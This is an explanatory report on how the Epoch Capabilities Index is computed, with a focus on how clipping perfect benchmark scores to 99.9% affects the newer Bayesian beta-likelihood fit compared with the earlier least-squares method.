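# How perfect benchmark scores affect the Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index

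## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the question of perfect scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for an AI model's general capability, estimated from the model's results on many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, launched the index in autumn 2025 and recalculates it as new results come in. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the number of tests as 41. The organisation uses the scores to rank models and to judge whether progress is speeding up. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

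Google DeepMind funded the research that produced the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described it shortly after the index appeared. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. The index is nevertheless Epoch AI's own product, and Epoch holds full rights to it.

On 17 November 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to a small technical choice in the calculation, the number that Epoch AI substitutes for a test result of exactly 100%. The need for a substitute arises when AI models become too good for a test.

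### Why single benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark is a shared set of test material and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers also run benchmarks while building a model to get a fairly cheap and quick signal of progress. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

Benchmarks usually stop separating the best models as AI improves, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems, is an example. In 2023 it separated models well. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 17%, the largest scored 70%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%, which left later models only eight percentage points to gain. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which of them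 is better. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the web summary of the research, explains that a really good model will score 100%, but so will an extremely good one. Scores near the bottom also fail to separate models. GPT-4 scored 1% on a much harder test, a mock version of the American competition AIME, and a far weaker model could hardly have done worse.

Ho and colleagues found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Tracking AI progress over a longer period therefore requires switching benchmarks, and a score of 60% on the new one has no obvious relation to a score of 95% on the old one.

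Scores become less informative gradually, starting well before 100%. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If the only information about a model is that it scored 50% on this tier, its estimated ECI is 161.6 ± 0.75. If it scored 95%, the estimate is 176 ± 4, a margin about five times as wide.

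Saturation does not normally produce perfect scores, though. Many benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so even a flawless model would score somewhat below 100%. In December 2026, the best results Epoch AI listed were 95% for GSM8K and 88% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, according to its *Baichuan2-13B* page. A score of exactly 100% is therefore unusual, and tends to come from a strong model on a test that has become easy for it.

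### Joining old and new benchmarks

Schools have long had a similar problem comparing pupils who sat different exams. Suppose one pupil scores 80% on this year's mathematics exam and another scored 60% on last year's. We can't tell from these scores alone who is better at mathematics. But if a group of other pupils sat both exams and averaged 85% on this year's and 50% on last year's, then last year's was much harder, and the pupil who scored 60% probably did better. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that turns this reasoning into a calculation. The models use all the results to estimate the test-takers' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, so they can compare people who never sat the same exam.

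In the ECI, the pupils are AI models and the papers are benchmarks. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Llama 2's smallest version has a result on GSM8K and GPT-5 has one on FrontierMath (25%), but they have none of the data set's three mathematics benchmarks in common. Two other models link them. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME, and GPT-5 mini scored 78% on the mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. Each linking model's scores indicate how much harder one test is than the other, so the calculation can place the 2023 Llama model and the 2025 GPT-5 on the same scale. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching" benchmarks together. Epoch estimates the benchmarks' difficulty from the scores rather than setting it by hand.

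The calculation assigns each AI model one number, its capability, which is the ECI. It assigns each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ECI at which a model would be expected to score 50%, and the slope describes how fast the expected score rises as ECI increases. Together, the two numbers define an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that is flat near 0%, steepest in the middle and flat again near 100%.

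Epoch AI's *Methodology* page illustrates slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. An AI model with an ECI of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes roughly 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at distinguishing models close to its difficulty level, but models reach near-perfect scores on it at a lower ECI.

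Unlike ordinary item response theory, which uses each test-taker's result on each question, the ECI uses only the overall score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results, and they wanted to include as wide a range of tests as possible. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions, but the calculation uses a single percentage for all of them. A perfect score is also entered as a single figure, with no record of how many questions the benchmark contains.

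Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single capability number is a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involved interpreting images. So a surprisingly high score on a single test can reflect a particular strength rather than general capability.

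### How to read the scale

Epoch AI fixes the scale using two well-known models, called anchor models. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These values are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them to put the scores in a convenient range. The 20-point gap between the two models sets the unit for all other scores. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, was slightly more than one such gap above GPT-5. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model from September 2023, scored 92 in December 2026 and ranked 228th of the 248 models that Epoch tracked.

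Epoch AI attaches no uncertainty to the anchor models' scores because those scores are fixed by definition. If a change in the data or the method shifts the underlying estimate for an anchor model, its published score stays the same and the other models' scores move instead.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ECI scores are meaningful only for comparing models. The *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test because both aim at a broad ability that shows up across many tasks. A record score does not establish that a model can do a given job. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models, including the two that then led the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. ECI gains can also be related to some other measures. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time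 horizon, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete.

In principle, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that these equal intervals, like those of IQ, come from the assumptions of the statistical model. This seems right, because the S-shaped curve converts percentages into ECI points, and a differently shaped curve would space the models differently, especially where they score close to 0% or 100%.

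A model's score can also change when its own results have not, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together. Baichuan2-13B had an ECI of 102 in the 2025 data, ten points more than in December 2026, although its GSM8K result was 53% both times. Strong models' scores usually move less. When Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, the scores of models above GPT-4's level moved by about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

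Finally, the scale has no upper limit, whereas every benchmark stops at 100%. Elo ratings in chess have no upper limit either, because a player can always be stronger than the current champion and get a higher rating.

### The vocabulary of the Bayesian calculation

The method that Epoch adopted in November 2026 is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, with a probability attached, rather than one best guess. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives two reasons for the change, which are that the uncertainty estimates are better justified and that the new method allows direct comparisons between models. An invented example can illustrate the four terms needed to follow the method. In this example, a benchmark has ten questions, and an AI model's ECI can only be 140, 146 or 156. At those levels, the model would have a 50%, 70% or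 90% probability, respectively, of getting each question right. It answers nine of the ten correctly.

The prior is the probability of each possibility before anyone looks at the result. If there is no reason to favour any of the three values, each gets a probability of one third. Epoch AI similarly uses priors for capability and difficulty that are flat over a very wide range, so that benchmark scores determine a model's estimated capability, rather than prior opinion about the model.

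The likelihood of an ECI value is the probability of the observed result if the model had that ECI. A model with an ECI of 140 would get exactly nine out of ten about 1% of the time, compared with 12% for a model at 146 and 39% for one at 156. These percentages need not add up to 100%, because each assumes a different ECI.

The posterior is the probability of each possibility after taking the result into account. Cahill's workshop notes on Bayesian statistics describe it as "proportional to likelihood times prior". Since the priors here are equal, rescaling the three likelihoods to add up to 100% gives posterior probabilities of 2% for an ECI of 140, 23% for 146 and 75% for 156. The average of the three values, weighted by these probabilities, is about 153. Epoch AI likewise publishes the posterior average as a model's ECI.

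A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the statistical model and the data. Epoch reports 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the posterior. In the example, 140 falls below the 5th percentile, so the interval runs from 146 to 156. Posteriors also allow two AI models to be compared directly. After the change of method, Bogaart and colleagues could estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

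### What Tim H found

Suppose the model in the example had answered all ten questions correctly. The likelihood of that result would be about 3% at an ECI of 146 and 35% at 156. At a fourth possible ECI of 173, with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, the likelihood would be 90%, and it would be even higher at higher ECIs. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model is not weak, but it doesn't indicate how strong the model is.

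Such scores pose a further difficulty because Epoch models benchmark results with a probability distribution that covers only numbers strictly between 0% and 100%. Epoch therefore replaces a perfect score with 99.9% before the fit, which is called clipping. In the LessWrong post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (17 November 2026), Tim H argued that the resulting ECI scores depend on how Epoch clips perfect scores.

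Most people would probably expect the choice of replacement for a perfect score to be harmless. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is less than one percentage point, and the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is less than a tenth of one. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a single mistake lowers the score to 99.8%, so no real result could fall between 99.9% and 100%. A perfect score is also only one of several results for any AI model in the index. And if a wide range of capabilities lead to nearly the same score at the top of a benchmark, tiny differences there would seem to have almost no influence on the estimate.

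Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Bayesian Numbers Look Firmer Than They Are*, argues that a Bayesian result can be fragile even when the arithmetic is entirely correct, because the method moves human judgement into the set-up of the calculation rather than removing it. He was not writing about the ECI, but Epoch's choice of 99.9% is a judgement of this sort. No AI model scored 99.9% on the benchmarks in question. Epoch had to pick a number below 100%, and 99% or 99.99% would have satisfied the mathematics equally well.

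## How benchmark results are prepared for the fit

Epoch AI prepares a model's raw results for the calculation in four steps. It picks the model's best result on each benchmark, corrects it for lucky guesses, corrects it for known errors in the benchmark, and finally replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Picking the best result and correcting for errors both make perfect scores more common.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the index's current settings, contains 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in the *Overview*. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own reports for the other 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only their most flattering results, but it expects its own tests and the independent leaderboards to reduce this bias, because those results are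 published whatever the outcome.

### Picking the best result

Many AI models can run at several levels of thinking effort, meaning the amount of reasoning they do before answering. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking and 78% with it. The two settings were separate entries, with ECI scores of 138 and 142.5. Under the current rule they count as one model, and only the 78% enters the fit. Epoch merges results only when the models share a name and a release date, so the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o remain separate.

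Epoch picks the best result separately for each benchmark, so one model's scores can come from different settings. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17% on FrontierMath at high effort and 19% at medium effort, so the medium result would count. Its best mock AIME result in the same data, 82%, came from high effort.

This rule is meant to capture the upper end of what each model can do, but the highest of several results usually includes some luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which then had 48 scored problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. Taking the better run gives 13%, whereas counting every problem solved in either run would give 17%.

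A model near the top of a benchmark can reach a perfect score by luck. For example, a model with a 98% chance of solving each of 41 problems would solve all of them in about 44% of runs. If Epoch tests it at three equally good settings, the chance of at least one perfect run rises to about 82%. These figures assume that every attempt is independent, which exaggerates the effect, because a model tends to fail on the same hard problems each time. Still, a model that Epoch tests at more settings has more chances to reach 100%.

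### Correcting for guesses and errors

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options should score about 25%. Epoch therefore rescales the results so that the score expected from guessing becomes zero. For example, a model that can solve 80% of the questions and guesses the rest should get about a quarter of the remaining 20% right by luck, for a raw score of 85%. The rescaling turns this back into 80%.

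Epoch makes a similar correction at the top when it knows that some of a benchmark's questions contain errors. It rescales the results so that the highest attainable score becomes 100%. A single formula covers both corrections:

adjusted score = (raw score − g) ÷ (c − g)

Here g is the score expected from guessing and c is the highest attainable score. For the four-option test, g is 25% and c is 100%, so a raw score of 85% becomes 60 ÷ 75, or 80%.

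The correction for guessing can't create a perfect score. It leaves 100% unchanged and lowers other high scores slightly. For example, a raw score of 97% on a four-option test becomes 96%. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

The correction for errors can turn a mediocre raw score into a perfect one. For example, Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath (v1) at 43% for Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems, and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest set. The highest attainable scores are therefore 57% and 60%. FrontierMath problems are not multiple-choice, so g is effectively zero and the correction simply divides the raw score by the highest attainable score. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5's 27% in the 2025 data becomes 47%, and a raw score of 57% would become 100%.

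Tier 4 has 48 scored problems, and 60% of 48 is 28.8. A model that solved 28 would have a raw score of 58.3% and an adjusted score of 97.2%. A model that solved 29 would have an adjusted score of 100.7%, which would count as a perfect score. GPT-5 Pro solved six, for an adjusted score of 20.8%, and at the time all the models Epoch had tested had together solved only nine different problems.

The correction makes sense if the flawed problems were impossible to get right. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch later corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which makes 19 flawed problems, or 40% of 48. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would deserve a perfect score. But a model may sometimes work out what a badly worded problem was meant to ask and give the expected answer, so it could reach 60% while still failing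 some sound problems.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated error rate. If Epoch had set the Tier 4 rate at 35% instead of 40%, 29 correct answers would give an adjusted score of 93%, and a perfect score would require 32. Overestimating the error rate can therefore give a model an undeserved perfect score.

Epoch has since reduced the need for this correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the corrected version to 12 June 2026. If a model has results on both versions, the fit uses only the v2 score. It still uses the v1 score for a model that Epoch has not retested.

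### Clipping at both ends

After these corrections, Epoch clips every score to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, because the beta distribution in its statistical model does not include exactly 0 or 1. Any score above 99.9% becomes 99.9%, and any score below 0.1% becomes 0.1%. The table shows the calculation for several results.

| Result | Raw score | After corrections | Value in the fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
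| Four-option test, good result | 85% | 80% | 0.800 |
| Four-option test, worse than chance | 23% | −2.7% | 0.001 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v1, 6 of 48 problems | 12.5% | 20.8% | 0.208 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v1, 28 of 48 problems | 58.3% | 97.2% | 0.972 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v1, 29 of 48 problems | 60.4% | 100.7% | 0.999 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v1, 33 of 48 problems | 68.8% | 114.6% | 0.999 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v2, every problem | 100% | 100% | 0.999 |

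Clipping removes the difference between 29 and 33 correct answers on Tier 4 v1. It also makes a perfect score look like a very precise measurement. A value of 0.999 corresponds to one mistake in a thousand, but the benchmark may have fewer than fifty questions.

Scores of zero are treated the same way, and they seem to have been more common than perfect scores in 2025. Epoch AI's data from that year contain seven FrontierMath results of 0.00, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, and no result of 1.00 on any of the three benchmarks. These scores are rounded to two decimal places, so some of the seven may not be exactly zero. One correct answer out of about 300 is 0.3%, which would appear as 0.00 but would not be clipped. At most seven results in that data set would therefore have been raised to the lower limit.

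### Perfect scores in Epoch's data

By late 2026, at least one model had scored 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4 v2, one of the hardest benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which compares GPT-5.2's results with the best that any model has achieved, lists this score but doesn't name the model responsible.

A score of 100% could be 99.6% rounded up, but the number of problems makes this unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. That leaves 41 for scoring, which fits GPT-5.2's result of 32%, or 13 out of 41. In a single run, one mistake would lower the score to 97.6%, which the page would show as 98%, so the model must have solved every problem.

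Models improved quickly on this benchmark. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, solved about a third of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, which is 36 of the 41 problems. The corrections in v2 probably helped make a perfect score possible.

Perfect scores are also less likely on benchmarks with more questions. The model in the earlier example, with a 98% chance of solving each problem, has a 44% chance of a perfect run on 41 problems. On the 285 non-public problems in the new version of Tiers 1–3, its chance would be about 0.3%. Perfect scores should therefore be most common on small benchmarks with few errors.

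OTIS Mock AIME looks like a natural candidate for perfect scores, though they may be harder to reach than its small number of problems suggests. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a set of 45 problems from three 15-problem exams, harder than the problems in the MATH Level 5 benchmark but easier than those in FrontierMath. GPT-5 has the best result in the 2025 data, 91% at high effort. GPT-4 scored 1%, which is less than the 2.2% that one correct answer out of 45 would give, so the published scores seem to be averages over several runs. A model would then have to solve all 45 problems in every run to score exactly 100%.

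Perfect scores seem uncommon on the benchmarks Epoch uses to compare leading models. The GPT-5.2 page gives the best score for six benchmarks, and only FrontierMath Tier 4 is at 100%. The other best scores are 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; 95% on Mystery Game Puzzles; 94% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge; and 83% on both Chess Puzzles and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. None of these five scores is high enough to be clipped. It is unclear from the best scores how many models share the 100% on Tier 4, but any that do are probably among the strongest in the index, where readers look most closely at small differences.

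### Which models enter the fit

According to Epoch AI's account of the Bayesian method, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after the corrections to receive an ECI. If it qualifies, all its scores enter the fit, including those near 0 or 1.

Suppose a model has adjusted scores of 100%, 97%, 85%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Four of these are in the required range, so the model qualifies and all six scores are used in the fit, with the perfect score entered as 0.999. A second model has scores of 100%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 60%, 50% and 30%. It has more results than the first model and is probably stronger if the benchmarks are similar, but Epoch leaves it out because only three of its scores are in the range.

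The rule applies to adjusted scores, so the raw scores that qualify differ between benchmarks. A raw score of 92% on a four-option test qualifies because it becomes 89% after adjustment, but a raw score of 55% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath v1 does not, because it becomes 96%.

Each model must have at least four scores in the middle range, so there is always some evidence of where its limits are. This rule excludes models whose results are nearly all at the extremes. A model with only perfect scores, for example, would be impossible to place on the index.

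The rule does not protect a qualifying model's estimate from its perfect scores, however, because it neither limits how many extreme scores a model can have nor gives them less weight. A model with four scores in the middle range and three perfect ones would enter the fit with all seven. The rule also doesn't change the clip value, which is the same for a model with ten middle-range scores as for one with four.

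Epoch AI's pages give different versions of this rule. Its list of benchmarks and the *FAQ* both list only four benchmark scores as the requirement, without a range. The stricter version appears with the description of the Bayesian method, so it is probably the newer one. For its separate indexes of particular fields, such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires at least two scores between 5% and 95%.

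It is also unclear when Epoch chose 0.999. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page dates the report on the Bayesian method to 4 November 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues announced the change a week later without mentioning clipping. The title of Tim H's post shows that Epoch was clipping perfect scores by 17 November. The page that gives the limits and the stricter inclusion rule has no date or revision history, so Epoch may have chosen them for the original release or revised them after the post.

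## The earlier fit and the Bayesian model that replaced it

Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the prepared scores. The 2025 method and the one that replaced it in November 2026 use the same S-shaped curve, but they treat the gap between the curve and an actual score differently. As a result, entering a perfect score as 100% rather than 99.9% matters more in one method than in the other.

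### The curve that both versions share

The curve is a logistic function:

μ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here μ is the expected score, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The expected score depends only on the slope times the difference between C and D.

Epoch AI gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. An AI model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above their shared difficulty of 145.4, so α(C − D) is 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI. The formula then gives the expected scores of 59% and 72% mentioned earlier. For Claude Fable 5.2, which has an ECI of 174, the expected scores are 91% and 99.8%.

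One extra ECI point raises the expected score by about α × μ × (1 − μ). In the middle of the curve, the increase is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. At an expected score of 95%, it is only 0.4 percentage points on WeirdML and 1.0 on ARC-AGI. Near the top of the curve, a small difference in expected score therefore corresponds to a large difference in ECI. On ARC-AGI, the expected score reaches 99% at an ECI of about 167 and 99.9% at about 178.

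Ho and colleagues chose this curve because they assumed that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the test is too hard or too easy, and that the transitions at both ends are smooth. These assumptions are a good reason to use an S-shaped curve, but they don't determine how quickly it should approach 100%.

### The least-squares fit

The original paper fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Only a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. Each model had about seven scores on average, so a single perfect score could be a seventh of the evidence about a model.

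The fit used least squares, a standard method that minimises the sum of the squared misses:

total error = sum of (observed score − μ)² + penalty

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until it can't reduce the total any further, which takes a few seconds. The penalty, known as L2 regularisation, discourages extreme values by growing with the squares of the estimated quantities. Ho and colleagues set its strength to 0.1. Without the penalty, an AI model with only perfect scores would have no best capability estimate, because the curve never quite reaches 100% and a higher capability would always fit slightly better.

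The formula also doesn't set the scale's zero point or unit. Expected scores stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5, at high effort, scored 2.65. If these two scores become 130 and 150, one unit of the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, would then have an ECI of 146.7, close to the 147.06 that Epoch AI listed in September 2026.

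The curve fitted the data fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The uncertainty estimates were weaker. To get an error bar, Ho and colleagues moved one AI model's capability away from its best estimate until the total error rose by 5%. The size of that shift shows how loosely the data constrain the estimate. But the 5% is a convention with no probability attached, so readers can't tell how likely the true value is to lie inside the error bar. If the total covers all 1,324 scores, the error bar also depends on how well the curve fits other AI models. Adding a few models that the curve fits badly would raise the total error and so widen the error bar even for a model whose own results had not changed.

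Epoch stopped using these error bars before it adopted the Bayesian method. Its September 2026 figures have 90% intervals, such as 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7. A 5% rise in error does not correspond to a 90% probability, so these intervals probably came from a different calculation.

### Why 99.9% and 100% were almost interchangeable

Least squares can use a score of exactly 100%. If the expected score is 95%, a perfect score misses it by 5.0 percentage points. If Epoch had entered 99.9% instead, the miss would have been 4.9 points. The squares of these misses are 25 and about 24, so the total error barely changes.

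The effect on the estimated capability is just as small. A result's influence on the estimate is proportional to the gap between the observed and predicted scores, so lowering 100% to 99.9% reduces that influence by 2%. The influence is also proportional to the steepness of the curve at that point, and the curve is almost flat near the top.

Suppose an AI model has only two results, a perfect score on ARC-AGI and 50% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.08. Assume the difficulties and slopes are fixed and there is no penalty. The second result alone would put the model at 160. Adding the perfect score raises the least-squares estimate to 160.74. Clipping the perfect score to 99.9% gives 160.73, and clipping it to 99% gives 160.59. In this example, almost any clip value close to 100% would give about the same index.

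This matches the intuition that a saturated benchmark is weak evidence of how strong a model is. Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks, and least squares does this by giving a benchmark more weight where its curve is steeper.

However, the method treats a five-point miss as equally serious everywhere on the scale. On a test of 100 independent questions, chance alone typically moves the score of an AI model with a 50% success rate by about five points in either direction, but it moves the score of a model with a 99% success rate by only about one point. A five-point miss is therefore ordinary in the middle of the scale but surprising at the top, and the method wastes some information by ignoring this.

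### Barry's Bayesian version

Alexander Barry, who now leads the work on the index, proposed a Bayesian version before Epoch introduced its own. He was an independent statistical consultant at the time and wrote a series of posts about the ECI. In May 2026, he announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that he would join Epoch on May 25 to manage the index. The third and last post was nearly finished at that point, and he noted that he had done its analysis before starting at Epoch.

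Other researchers adopted Barry's approach before Epoch did. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which rebuilds the index with human test-takers alongside the AI models. The lab credits the Bayesian version to Barry and follows his post in using the beta distribution for the noise in benchmark scores. This choice of distribution, which makes perfect scores a problem, was public at least two months before it reached the official index. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry presented Epoch's version on 4 November 2026.

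### The beta likelihood

The Bayesian method keeps the logistic curve but adds a description of how real scores scatter around it. It treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. The probability density at a score y is proportional to

y^(a − 1) × (1 − y)^(b − 1)

where a = μφ and b = (1 − μ)φ. The expected score μ fixes the average of the distribution and the precision φ fixes how tightly scores cluster around it. As Heiss (2024), in *Beta regression*, points out, an analyst can model the two separately. Epoch lets the precision differ between benchmarks but not between AI models.

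Epoch doesn't estimate φ directly. It estimates a noise level σ for each benchmark, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%, and converts it:

φ = (1 − 4σ²) ÷ (4σ²)

The conversion makes the noise shrink towards the ends of the scale. The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1 − μ) ÷ (φ + 1), and with this φ the term φ + 1 equals 1 ÷ (4σ²). The standard deviation is therefore

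2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

For a benchmark with σ = 0.1, φ is 24. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 8 points at 80%, 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. A score five points below the curve is therefore half a standard deviation away at an expected score of 50%, but two and a half at 99%. As a result, the Bayesian fit penalizes misses near the top much more heavily than least squares did.

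The percentage of correct answers on a test of independent questions varies in the same way. A noise level of 0.1 corresponds to a test of 25 questions, and one of 0.05 to a test of 100. But σ isn't tied to the actual number of questions. MMLU has 16,000 questions, so chance alone would produce a noise level of only about 0.004. If the fit finds a much higher value, most of the scatter must have other causes, such as some AI models being unusually good or bad at that kind of test.

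Because σ varies by benchmark, the Bayesian model also gives a noisy benchmark less weight than a consistent one, whereas the sum of squared misses weights them equally. This seems a clear improvement if the beta distribution describes the scatter well. The Policy Lab's four-axis version offers a partial check. Real scores landed near the middle of its predicted ranges too often, so the ranges were too wide. Epoch's model may not have this problem, since the Policy Lab's version uses different data and four capabilities per model.

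### Why the beta distribution excludes 0 and 1

At a perfect score, y is 1 and the factor (1 − y)^(b − 1) becomes 0^(b − 1), which is zero if b is greater than 1 and infinite if b is less than 1. Since b equals (1 − μ)φ, it falls as the expected score μ rises. A perfect score would therefore have a likelihood of zero at lower capabilities and an infinite likelihood at higher ones, and these values can't be turned into sensible probabilities. The factor y^(a − 1) causes the same problem at a score of 0.

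Software adds the logarithms of likelihoods rather than multiplying the likelihoods. The logarithm of the density contains the term (b − 1) × ln(1 − y), which is undefined at y = 1 because zero has no logarithm. One result with y = 1 among more than a thousand is enough to stop the fit.

Clipping is a common way around this. In a teaching example with data on proportions, Heiss replaces a value of 1 with 0.999, the same number Epoch uses, and labels the step "Cheat a little" in his code. Clipping lets the calculation run, but it isn't part of the beta distribution.

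### Priors and constraints

A Bayesian fit also needs a prior for every unknown quantity. Epoch sets its priors on a raw scale, before converting the results to ECI points. Several are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is always positive. The table lists all the priors. For the lognormal ones, the spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

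| Quantity | Prior on the raw scale | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each AI model | Flat from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Flat from −50 to 50 | All difficulties add up to 0 |
| Slope of each benchmark | Lognormal, median 1, spread τ_α | All slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise σ of each benchmark | Lognormal, median σ_median, spread τ_σ | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| τ_α, the spread of the slopes | Lognormal, median 0.5, spread 0.5 | None |
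| σ_median, the typical noise | Lognormal, median 0.1, spread 0.5 | None |
| τ_σ, the spread of the noise | Lognormal, median 0.5, spread 0.5 | None |

The flat priors cover a far wider range than the AI models do. The slopes must multiply to 1, so a typical slope is 1 on the raw scale. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI are typical benchmarks, with slopes that average about 0.13 per ECI point, one raw unit is worth roughly eight ECI points, and the prior for capability spans almost 800. Claude Fable 5.2 and Baichuan2-13B, at opposite ends of the index, are only 82 points apart. Because the prior is flat, it doesn't discourage extreme estimates within its range. The penalty in the least-squares fit did, so in this respect the Bayesian estimates depend more on the scores.

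The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical: the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes and noise levels usually vary. This helps most with benchmarks that have few results. If a benchmark has scores from only five AI models, those scores might match an extremely steep curve by chance. The prior pulls that slope towards the typical value, and the pull weakens as results accumulate. With a spread of 0.5, about two thirds of slopes would lie between 0.6 and 1.65 on the raw scale.

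The upper limit of 0.5 on the noise follows from the formula for φ. At σ = 0.5, φ is zero, and above that it would be negative, which a beta distribution does not allow. The limit is also the largest standard deviation, 50 percentage points, that scores between 0% and 100% can have when they average 50%. They reach it only if half of them are 0% and the other half 100%.

The earlier fit used WinoGrande to fix the position and unit of the scale. The Bayesian model fixes them without relying on a single benchmark. It requires the difficulties to add up to 0, which sets the position, and the slopes to multiply to 1, which sets the unit.

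### Sampling the posterior

Epoch AI's benchmark list includes 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models with a published score, slightly more than the 248 models in its December ranking. The Bayesian model therefore has 444 unknowns, with one capability per AI model, three quantities per benchmark and the three shared ones. No formula gives their joint posterior, so Epoch uses the software PyMC to draw random samples from it. Each draw is a complete set of values for all the unknowns, and combinations that fit the scores and the priors better appear more often.

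The unknowns are hard to sample because they depend on each other. For instance, a higher estimate of a benchmark's difficulty raises the estimated capability of the AI models that took it, since the same scores then imply more ability. Epoch therefore estimates these correlations in a short pilot run and uses them in the main fit, which has four independent runs, or chains, of 1,000 draws each. Without the pilot, each chain would need about 12,000 draws. Epoch reports that the pilot saves time without changing the results.

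Epoch accepts a fit only if the four chains agree closely, the draws contain at least as much information about every unknown as 400 independent draws, and the software detects no numerical trouble in following the posterior. If a fit fails, Epoch repeats it with more draws, up to 16,000 per chain. As a last resort, it drops the pilot and allows up to 32,000.

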